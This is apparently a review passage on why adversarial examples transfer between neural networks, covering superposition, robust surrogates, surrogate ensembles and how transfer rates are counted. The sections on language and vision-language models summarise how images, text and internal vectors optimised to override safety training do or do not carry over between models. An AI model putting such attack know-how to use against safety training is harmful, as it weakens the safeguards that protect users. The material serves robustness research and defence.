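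With a small budget, most successful attacks on an ordinary network exploited something specific to that network. At 8/255, almost none did.

This measure identifies features by whether an attack affects other networks, so it cannot show by itself that shared features cause transfer. A small attack might also follow a shared direction but fail to transfer because it stops just past the first network's boundary. Two other tests by Crawford and colleagues provide better evidence. In their version of the relabelling experiment, attacks built not to transfer were less informative, giving 7.8% accuracy compared with 33.4% for ordinary PGD attacks. They were also more fragile. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images, the original label returned for 86% of the attacks built not to transfer, but for only 4.5% of the ordinary ones.

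Sharpness-aware training mainly removed the weaknesses specific to one model. The smallest $\ell_2$ change needed to manipulate the features shared with other networks averaged 0.38 with or without this training, and 1.61 with adversarial training.

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with rebuilt training images. Under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a network trained on these images was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks on the first of these networks still used features that other networks shared. Robust features seem to be partly built from non-robust ones, so a new network can relearn the non-robust features even from images rebuilt to exclude them.

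### The same images with a different training task

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that attacks do not transfer between every pair of networks trained on the same images, which is evidence that useful patterns in the data are not the whole explanation. They compared ordinary classifiers with networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, removing noise, or recognising two altered copies of one image. They trained a linear layer on top of each of these networks to turn it into a classifier.

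Attacks transferred well between ordinary classifiers with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when they shared an architecture. Li and colleagues also trained networks of each type on images that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.31 times what the same method achieved on natural images, compared with 0.79 times for robust features.

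Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular training task and not real properties of images. Their results support the first half of this claim better than the second, because a pattern can predict the label in new images without helping a network fill in missing patches. Engstrom and colleagues had already said that not every model would learn every useful feature. Even so, an explanation of transfer has to include the networks' training task as well as their training images.

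### Concepts that share dimensions

Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, use "feature" differently, to mean a concept that a network represents as a direction in one of its layers. A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet distinguishes 1,000 classes using a layer with 512 dimensions.

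The directions that represent concepts cannot all be perpendicular, so strengthening one concept also changes how strongly the network represents others. This is called interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many concepts so that their interference adds up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in a task simple enough to check exactly. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network computes a hidden layer $h = W_e x$ with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then gives each class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h$. To change the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the attacker must raise

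$$(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e x.$$

This is linear in $x$, so the best perturbation under an $\ell_2$ budget points along its gradient:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

The formula gives the boundary normal in the input space. Moving along this normal changes each input number in proportion to how well that number's direction in the hidden layer matches $w_k - w_j$.

Suppose two networks each arrange five classes evenly around a circle in a two-dimensional hidden layer, but in different orders. Each class has one input number and one direction in the hidden layer, which the network uses both to store evidence for the class and to calculate its score. The table gives the best input change for an attack from class A to class B, up to a common factor.

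| Evidence for | Direction in first network | Best change for first network | Direction in second network | Best change for second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | −0.69 | 0° | −1.81 |
| B | 72° | +0.69 | 144° | +1.81 |
| C | 144° | +1.12 | 288° | −1.12 |
| D | 216° | 0 | 72° | 0 |
| E | 288° | −1.12 | 216° | +1.12 |

In the first network, the largest changes are to the evidence for C and E, although the attacker only wants to replace A with B. If an input has evidence of 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for each of the others, a perturbation of length 0.11 brings it to the first network's boundary between A and B. Making B the correct answer would take a perturbation of length 0.21, so an attacker can fool the network while A remains correct.

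In the toy networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained, perturbations found by PGD closely matched the formula, with an average cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But the formula is correct for any linear network, with or without superposition, so this match is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a better test, the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. The network then stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. When the researchers kept the hidden layer's size fixed and added classes, the networks became steadily less robust.

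### Correlated data and similar arrangements

The two networks in the table also show why attacks may fail to transfer. The cosine between their best changes is zero, because the effects on A and B cancel the effects on C and E. An attack on the first network therefore does not change the second network's score difference between A and B, even though both networks learned the same task.

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to represent seven classes in two dimensions and varied which inputs tended to be active together. They compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data.

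| Training data | Effect on the hidden layer | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs active independently | Classes at arbitrary angles | 5% |
| Inputs active in pairs | Each pair perpendicular, the rest free to vary | 33% |
| Inputs correlated around a ring of classes | Order of the classes fixed | 98% |

When inputs are independent, no arrangement is better than another. Seven classes can be assigned to seven evenly spaced directions in 360 ways, not counting rotations and mirror images, so two networks will rarely learn the same arrangement. Correlations make some arrangements better than others, because classes that are often active together cause fewer errors if they interfere less. Networks trained from different starting weights then end up with nearly the same arrangement.

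The arrangements do not need to have the same orientation. Suppose that a matrix $Q$ rotates every direction in one network to give the other, so that the second network has $QW_e$ and $Qw_c$ in place of $W_e$ and $w_c$. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, the best perturbation is unchanged:

$$(QW_e)^\top(Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^\top(w_k - w_j).$$

One possible reason the gradients of separately trained networks align is that correlated data fix the angles between concepts inside each network, and these angles determine which input changes are most effective.

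### Evidence from larger networks

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on four sets of photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They predicted, from the final weights alone, how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining classes. For example, an attack that made one network classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for horse and raised its score for ship. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

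Part of this trend comes from the test itself. With a two-dimensional layer, two numbers determine the effects on all ten classes, so the prediction and the result can't differ in many ways. The layer also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for a ten-dimensional layer.

Two other results apply more directly to ordinary networks. Networks trained from different starting weights had similar patterns of interference, with correlations of at least 0.80 on every dataset. A stronger penalty on large weights acted much like a narrow layer. With the stronger penalty, 95% of the variation was contained in 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation between predicted and actual attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

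These tests examine the structure of attacks, whereas the transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98% come from the toy task. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with plenty of capacity.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that the number of features a network stores per dimension can affect its vulnerability to attack, and vice versa. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. When each feature was active less often, the networks stored more features per dimension and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. However, vulnerability fell temporarily when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, which suggests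 that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as expected if those networks have less superposition. Reconstruction accuracy is an indirect measure of superposition, and nobody has yet shown that reducing superposition in a real network leads to fewer successful attacks.

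Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because an attack activates interfering combinations of concepts that are useful in themselves, and a new network can learn those concepts from the altered images. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two theories more directly, using synthetic data in which the researchers chose in advance which features were robust. Adversarial training removed exactly the non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. At least in toy models, non-robust features and superposition can be parts of one process.

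### Perturbing the input or the hidden layer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, asked how much of two networks has to match for an attack to transfer. Their proof uses a network that turns an input into a list of $H$ internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, and computes the output $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network uses the internal numbers $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel:

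$$(Q^\top w) \cdot Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones, so a perturbation has the same effect on both.

Now suppose the attacker adds the same perturbation $\delta$ directly to each network's internal numbers. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. These changes generally differ because the same list of numbers represents different things in the two networks.

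Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best internal attack on the first network points along $w$. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the ratio of the second network's change to the first's is the cosine between $w$ and a random direction. It averages zero, so the attack is as likely to move the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. For large $H$, its average size is

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

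or about 0.012 for $H = 4{,}096$. Gupta and colleagues describe the damage as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but this average falls only as $1/\sqrt{H}$, so four times as many dimensions halve it. It is the chance of a large ratio that falls exponentially:

$$P(|R| \ge t) \le 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that the second network shows at least a tenth of the effect, in either direction, is at most about 1 in 390 million.

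A rotation ruins this internal attack, but it leaves the best attack unchanged in the work of Stevinson and colleagues. The results are consistent because the two attacks add their perturbations at different places. A change to the input passes through the second network's first layer, which rotates it along with everything else. A change added to the hidden layer skips that step and keeps the first network's orientation. "Aligned geometry" therefore means different things in the two papers. For input attacks, it's enough that the angles between concepts match, while an internal attack also needs the concepts to point in the same absolute directions.

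Even the angles do not have to match if the networks compute the same function. The matrix $Q$ can stretch the hidden layer and change every angle in it, as long as the output weights compensate. However, assuming that the networks compute the same function is a strong assumption, because two accurate networks may agree on natural images and still respond differently to altered ones, as the two five-class networks do.

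Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction with ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations of the input pixels fooled the other networks about as often as the network they were made on, or slightly less often. Perturbations of hidden layers rarely transferred, although attacks on the first hidden layer sometimes did. The pixel budgets were larger than the usual 8/255, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well small perturbations transfer.

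Language models followed the same pattern when attacks tried to override their safety training. Text attacks can transfer between models, but internal vectors optimised on one model mostly failed on others. These vectors did transfer between fine-tuned versions of a single model, whose internal activity was nearly identical (average cosine similarity above 0.9). The average between independently developed models was below 0.05.

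### Image attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images. Many pass an image through a vision encoder, then through a projector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors that a language model can process. In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. both reported that images optimised to override one model's safety training did not work on other models. This was surprising because attacks on image classifiers and text attacks on language models often transfer.

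Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on the language model like an internal perturbation, because it reaches the model as vectors rather than text. They found that the projector's output vectors were dissimilar in every pair of models they compared. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised these vectors directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer. Text attacks developed on two models also worked on some of 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100%. These attacks tended to work better when the source and target models shared a language model.

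The proof does not directly cover this case. Both vision-language models receive the same pixels, so an altered image is an input perturbation and would transfer perfectly if the two complete systems computed the same function. A more precise explanation is that separately trained projectors make the systems respond differently to unusual images, even if they describe ordinary photographs the same way. An outside attacker cannot use the internal vectors that transferred, because the target accepts only images and text.

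*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) points to two other differences. Vision encoders weight different regions of the same image, so an attack on one encoder may alter parts that matter little to another. The regions that matter most to an encoder also differ from those the language model relies on when it writes an answer, so a perturbation can change the encoder's output substantially with little effect on the answer.

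Whether an attack transfers also depends on the attacker's goal. *VisInject* (2026) compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four vision-language models, with one answer in each pair for a clean image and the other for an altered image. At least 99% of the answers changed for every transformer-style model tested, but the altered image rarely made a model produce the content that the attacker had chosen. The study does not separate transfer from direct attacks, but it shows that altered images change answers far more often than they control them. An image that fails to control another model's answer can still affect it.

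*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that image attacks can transfer. It developed a single perturbation for many images and tested it on three other models and on other image collections. The perturbation transferred better between models than between collections. The study judged attacks partly by how far the answers departed from reference captions, and causing such departures is easier than overriding safety training. The failures reported in 2024 therefore do not show that vision-language models lack shared weaknesses.

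### Predictions that separate the explanations

Changing the network while keeping the data fixed would help distinguish between the two main theories. If superposition is the cause, giving a network more dimensions should make it less vulnerable, as it does in the toy task, whereas a larger network should still learn useful but fragile patterns in the data if those are the cause. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions in its last hidden layer, far more than it needs to keep CIFAR-10's ten classes perpendicular, yet PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.7% in the tests by Crawford and colleagues. Crowding among the class directions alone therefore probably doesn't explain that network's vulnerability. Interference between other concepts in earlier layers could still explain it, but testing this requires a way to control superposition in real networks.

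The theories also differ on what a perturbation contains. Ilyas and colleagues expect patterns that normally accompany the target class, while Stevinson and colleagues expect combinations of concepts that rarely occur together in natural data. Repeating the relabelling experiment on the toy task could distinguish the two, because on that task researchers can remove the target class's own evidence from each perturbation before training a new network. If the new network still learned the task, the remaining changes would have to be useful patterns in the data. If it learned nothing even though the attacks transferred, shared interference would be enough to explain the transfer without such patterns.

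Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained on different tasks. This result does not favour either theory, because a different task could lead a network to learn different patterns or to arrange the same concepts differently.

Comparing vision-language systems that share some components but not others can help identify what prevents image attacks from transferring. If separately trained projectors are the obstacle, attacks should transfer much better between systems with the same encoder and projector, even when one system's language model is a fine-tuned version of the other's. If the main obstacle is the difficulty of forcing a chosen answer, sharing these components should help less, and attacks that only disturb the answer should transfer even between systems with different projectors.

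## Which surrogates produce attacks that transfer

PGD exploits both weaknesses specific to the surrogate's weights and weaknesses the surrogate shares with other networks. Attackers can favour the shared weaknesses by changing how they search or by choosing a better surrogate.

### When an attack overfits its surrogate

A network overfits when it fits its training data too closely to do well on new data. A perturbation can overfit a surrogate in a similar way. The attacker fits the perturbation to the surrogate and hopes it will also fool a model that wasn't used to create it, but it may fit the surrogate too closely to transfer.

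Plain PGD follows only the latest gradient. Attacks with momentum keep a running total,

$$g^{t+1} = \mu g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1},$$

and step along its signs. The number $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Components that keep the same sign build up, while those that flip from step to step cancel. The flipping components are more likely to come from small wrinkles in the surrogate's loss than from patterns that other models share.

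Attackers can also transform the image before computing each gradient, usually by resizing it slightly at random and padding it back to its original size. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it can't depend on the exact position of a few pixels.

Other methods look for flat maxima, where the loss stays high when the input moves slightly. Suppose that the surrogate's loss has a peak of height $h$ and curvature $c$, and that the target's loss has the same peak a distance $s$ away. The target's loss at the surrogate's peak is then about

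$$h - \tfrac{1}{2}cs^2.$$

With $s = 1$, a sharp peak of height 5 and curvature 8 gives a loss of 1 on the target, while a lower but flatter peak of height 4 and curvature 2 gives a loss of 3. Flatness can't help if the target has no similar peak nearby. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical work that links flatness to transfer, and another analysis that finds flatness insufficient by itself.

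The choice of surrogate can matter more than these improvements to the search. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), Zhang, Hu and colleagues used ResNet-18 surrogates to attack a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255. PGD succeeded about 54% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, and adding momentum raised this to 58%. Plain PGD reached 83% with a surrogate trained with both sharpness-aware minimisation and a penalty on large input gradients.

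### Resizing can help or hurt

Many attacks apply random resizing by default. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that resizing helps with ordinary surrogates but often hurts with robust (adversarially trained) ones. They used two ResNet-50 surrogates, one of each kind, to attack four ImageNet networks with other architectures, allowing perturbations of up to 16/255. Resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with the ordinary surrogate and lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the robust one, though the robust surrogate still did better.

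Jiang and Chen propose that resizing averages away noise in the gradient but also shifts its direction. Ordinary surrogates have noisy gradients. After random changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel value, the ordinary surrogate's gradient had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with its original gradient, compared with 0.98 for the robust surrogate.

A simplified calculation shows how the same operation can have opposite effects. Let the useful part of the gradient have length 1 and the noise an average squared length of $v$. Suppose that resizing adds an unwanted perpendicular part of squared length $b$, and that the attack averages over $K$ resized copies. The cosine with the useful direction changes from about

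$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b+v/K}}.$$

Based on Jiang and Chen's measurements, $v$ is about 1 for the ordinary surrogate and 1/37 for the robust one. If $b = 0.25$ and $K = 10$, the cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.86 for the ordinary surrogate and falls from 0.99 to 0.89 for the robust one. Real resizing doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and Jiang and Chen present their explanation only as a possible one.

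Adding resizing to ten attack methods lowered the robust surrogate's success rate with all ten and raised the ordinary surrogate's with nine, although many of the changes were smaller than two percentage points. The effect was only a few points on CIFAR-10 and close to zero on CIFAR-100. Researchers who test a defence with a robust surrogate should therefore run the attack both with and without resizing, or they may overestimate the defence.

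### Why a little adversarial training helps

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarially training the surrogate with a small budget improves transfer, but that transfer worsens as the budget grows. They attribute this to two opposing effects.

Adversarial training makes the surrogate's loss smoother. Let $\sigma$ be the largest curvature of the loss at a training image, and let $r$ be the training budget. If the loss is at a minimum there, the worst loss within the budget is approximately

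$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma r^2.$$

Lowering this worst-case loss therefore means lowering the curvature, and the penalty on curvature grows with $r^2$. The gradient of a smoother surrogate changes less along the attack's path.

But adversarial training also reduces gradient alignment with ordinary targets. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because the altered training images no longer follow the distribution of natural ones. At small training budgets, the surrogate quickly becomes smoother and loses little alignment. At larger budgets, it is already smooth and alignment keeps falling.

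Other changes to the training data support this explanation. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. At its strongest setting, and with a budget of 8/255, it cut the success rate against a VGG16 network from 71.4% to 15.7%. In a separate measurement, CutMix reduced the average gradient cosine with an ordinary VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.036. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be less certain of each label, made surrogates smoother but reduced the success rate to below 50%, so smoothness alone is not enough. Sharpness-aware training raised the cosine to 0.196 and the success rate to 94.1%.

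Data augmentation such as CutMix usually helps a network generalise to new images but can make attacks built on that network transfer less well, so the surrogates that generalise best are not always the best ones to use. Across all of Zhang and colleagues' surrogates, smoothness and gradient alignment together accounted for 69–92% of the variation in success rates, depending on the target and attack budget. These two properties are also the main quantities in the *TRS* bounds.

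On CIFAR-10, smoothness became a better predictor of success as the attack budget grew, and alignment became a worse one. For a ResNet-50 target, smoothness's correlation with success rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255. Alignment describes only the attack's starting point, and its correlation with success fell from 0.91 to 0.76 over the same range.

Jiang and Chen show the rise and fall most clearly, because they varied the training budget while keeping the surrogate's architecture and training method fixed. They used six ResNet-50 networks to attack Swin-B, a vision transformer, with an attack budget of 16/255.

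| Surrogate's training budget | Success without resizing | Success with resizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Without resizing, the smallest training budget more than doubled the success rate compared with ordinary training, and the largest gave almost no improvement. Studies that use different training budgets can therefore reach opposite conclusions about robust surrogates.

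### Comparing studies of robust surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, concluded that adversarially trained surrogates produce more transferable attacks. They trained 36 architectures, but their main transfer test used four small ones as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on 181 models. They found that attackers generally do best with an ordinary surrogate against an ordinary target and a defended surrogate against a defended one. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks models by robustness.

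The table shows the share of images that the targets misclassified. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are averages over all nine attacks and use the defended surrogate with median robustness.

| Study, data and attack budget | Ordinary target, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary target, robust surrogate | Robust target, ordinary surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% | 51.9% | 86.8% |
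| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 77.4% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | 57.4% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ImageNet, 4/255 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.4% | 5.8% |

The gap between the last row and the others is partly due to different counting rules. *Shared Vulnerabilities* counted only images that every model classified correctly before the attack, while the other rows include ordinary mistakes. The defended ImageNet targets of Fenaux and colleagues already misclassified 28.3% of unaltered images, so a rate of 30.0% means the attacks added 1.7 percentage points. The figures in the last row also come from different pairs of architectures, so comparisons across that row are rough.

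Robust surrogates did better against robust targets in every row. The results conflict for ordinary targets, probably in large part because the surrogates were trained differently. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates with a budget of 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, a combination that nearly doubled the success rate in Jiang and Chen's test. RobustBench ranks models by how well they withstand changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so its models have usually had much stronger training for their image size.

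The result for one of the nine attacks used by Fenaux and colleagues supports this explanation. That attack first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which probably removes some of the surrogate's robustness. With this attack, the median defended surrogate made ordinary CIFAR-10 targets misclassify 91.9% of images. None of the other eight attacks exceeded 30%.

The attack budget also affects which surrogate works better. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Zhang and colleagues, an adversarially trained surrogate did better than an ordinary one on only two of four targets at 4/255. At 16/255, it did better on three and tied on the fourth. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, PGD attacks with a budget of 16/255 fooled ordinary targets 78.5% of the time when generated on a robust Swin-B, but 6.2% of the time when generated on an ordinary ResNet-50.

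*Shared Vulnerabilities* warns that such a large budget may succeed by damaging the image's content. Both attacks had the same budget, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation, but robust networks may direct the attack towards parts of the image that also matter to people. Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced two versions of one network. The robust version relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. Changing the parts the robust version relies on may weaken the evidence that any model, or a person, would use.

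The transfer that *Shared Vulnerabilities* reports among robust classifiers is strong only relative to the success rate of attacks with full access to the target. Transferred PGD attacks fooled another robust classifier 5.8% of the time on average, slightly less than a fifth of the full-access rate. These classifiers are hard to fool even with full access, which gave success rates of 14–42%.

Transfer was much stronger among purifiers, which try to remove perturbations before an image reaches the classifier. At 4/255, an attack optimised through one purifier defeated eight others 58–96% of the time. But every system in this test used the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had full access to it. An attacker without that access would usually need a surrogate for the classifier as well.

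Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates produce better attacks on other defended models. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, chose one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each chosen model as a surrogate to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They concluded that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor.

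That test is too small to settle the question, because with ten surrogates a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. A correlation can also miss a relationship that rises and then falls. The result therefore doesn't contradict Jiang and Chen's sweep, which included lightly trained surrogates and measured attacks on an ordinary target.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

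Attackers can also avoid overfitting by attacking an ensemble of surrogates, usually by raising the surrogates' average loss. Yao and colleagues analyse this approach by treating the target and the surrogates as random draws from the same distribution of trained models.

Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss at an altered image $x$ over all the models in this distribution, and let $x^*$ be the image within the perturbation budget that makes this average largest. The transferability error of $x$ is

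$$TE(x) = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x).$$

An error of zero means that no other allowed change would raise the average loss further.

For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, suppose that each model outputs a number $f(x)$ and has the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average output over all models. Each model's error then has two parts:

$$f(x) - y = \left(f(x)-\bar f(x)\right) + \left(\bar f(x)-y\right).$$

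The first bracket averages to zero over the models, so the cross term disappears when both sides are squared and averaged. This leaves

$$L_P(x) = \left(\bar f(x)-y\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var} f(x),$$

and therefore

$$TE(x) = L_P(x^*) - \underbrace{\left(\bar f(x)-y\right)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\operatorname{Var} f(x)}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

Yao and colleagues take this to mean that attackers should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse, but the equation only weakly supports the advice about diversity. Suppose the correct label is $+1$ and there are three possible targets. If an altered image makes all three output −1, vulnerability is 4, diversity is 0, and the image fools every target. If another altered image produces outputs of 1, −1 and −3, vulnerability is still 4 but diversity is 2.67, so the transferability error is lower even though this image fools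 only two targets. This happens because squared loss gives so much weight to the most extreme output. The equation also describes how the targets respond to a finished attack, not how the choice of surrogates affects the attack.

### What more surrogates can guarantee

Yao and colleagues also prove a bound that does depend on the surrogates. Let $L_E(x)$ be the average loss over the $N$ surrogates, and suppose that the attack finds the image $x$ that maximises it. Since $L_E(x^*)$ cannot be larger than $L_E(x)$,

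$$TE(x) \le \left[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\right] + \left[L_E(x) - L_P(x)\right].$$

Each bracket is the error from using $N$ surrogates to estimate an average over all models. If the estimate is accurate at every allowed image, the attack is close to the best one.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the full bound is

$$TE(x) \le 4R_N + \beta\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}.$$

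Here $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The complexity term $R_N$ measures how easy it is, after randomly dividing the surrogates into two groups, to find an input that has a high loss on one group and a low loss on the other. The easier this is, the more the attack can overfit. For fully connected networks, the upper bound on $R_N$ grows with the size of the weights and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. $H$ measures how strongly the surrogates' weights depend on one another, and equals 1 if they are independent.

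The bound therefore supports using more surrogates, making them less dependent on one another, and simplifying them if the attack overfits. Extra copies of one network add no new information, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

The guarantee is weak. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the surrogates are independent, and $\delta = 0.05$. Even with the most favourable $\alpha$ and a complexity term of zero, the bound on the transferability error for 18 surrogates is about 2.3, but this error can never exceed 1. The bound is uninformative with fewer than 92 surrogates.

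### The test with 54 models

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used six architectures, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of penalty on large weights. They then attacked a separately trained ResNet-18, using up to 18 of the small networks per attack.

Attacks succeeded more often as the number of surrogates grew, but the researchers added fully connected networks first and convolutional ones later. The target was convolutional, so some of the gain may have come from using surrogates more similar to the target rather than from using more surrogates.

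The experiment gives little evidence that diversity, measured as the variance of the surrogates' predictions, matters. When the researchers increased the number of attack steps, the variance was about a tenth the size of the loss. When they added surrogates on CIFAR-10, the variance was about a hundredth the size of the vulnerability term, and it sometimes fell while attack success rose. It was therefore too small to explain much of the improvement. Surrogates could still be diverse in other ways that matter, such as having different gradients.

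The evidence on surrogate complexity is also mixed. In a 2025 conference presentation, Yao and colleagues reported that loosening a limit on the surrogates' weights first improved transfer and then reduced it, so a surrogate can apparently be too simple as well as too complex.

A good single surrogate can also beat an ensemble of weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues made an ensemble by continuing to train an ordinary network at a high learning rate and saving several versions of it. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-121 with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the ensemble raised the success rate from 36.4% to 53.4%. A single surrogate trained with sharpness-aware minimisation and a penalty on input gradients reached 64.5%. Versions of the same network are far from independent, so a more varied ensemble might do better.

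### Does disclosing a defence help attackers?

If the best surrogate depends on whether the target is defended, a company that announces its defence helps attackers choose a surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the attacker and the company each choose a defended or an undefended model. The table gives the share of images that the target misclassifies under one momentum-based attack on ImageNet.

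| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the company's choice is secret, it does best to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time. Either surrogate then gives the attacker an expected error rate of 36.1%. If the company has to commit to one choice and disclose it, it does best with a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate and achieves an error rate of 36.4%, which is 0.34 percentage points higher than when the choice is secret.

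Fenaux and colleagues conclude that disclosing only whether a model is defended can reduce its security. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the advantage was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. These differences are very small for a test on 5,000 ImageNet images, where a single model's measured error rate of 36% has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

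Secrecy helps the defender little in this game because a strategic attacker already expects a defence and uses a defended surrogate about 95% of the time. An attacker who wrongly assumed that the target was undefended would achieve 30.0% instead of 36.4%, so that attacker would gain 6.4 points from the announcement. Many researchers who test attacks have made this mistake. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from undefended surrogates added 4.6 points to the error rate of defended targets, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.2.

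## How often adversarial examples transfer in experiments

Published transfer rates range from under 10% to over 95%, partly because studies use different models and attacks, and partly because researchers count different things.

### Four rates from one experiment

Suppose a researcher alters 100 images to fool a surrogate and then submits them to a target. The table groups the images by how the target classified the original and by whether the attack fooled the surrogate.

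| Target's answer to the original | Attack fools the surrogate | Images | Target wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 60 | 24 |
| Right | No | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong | Yes | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong | No | 5 | 5 |

The target misclassifies 46 of the 100 altered images, or 46%. Among the 80 images that the target classified correctly before they were altered, the rate is 26/80, or 32.5%. The fooling rate $Q/P$ of Gu and colleagues includes only the 75 images that fooled the surrogate, which gives 39/75, or 52%. Applying both conditions gives 24/60, or 40%. The four rates agree only in special cases, such as when both models classify every original correctly and the attack always fools the surrogate.

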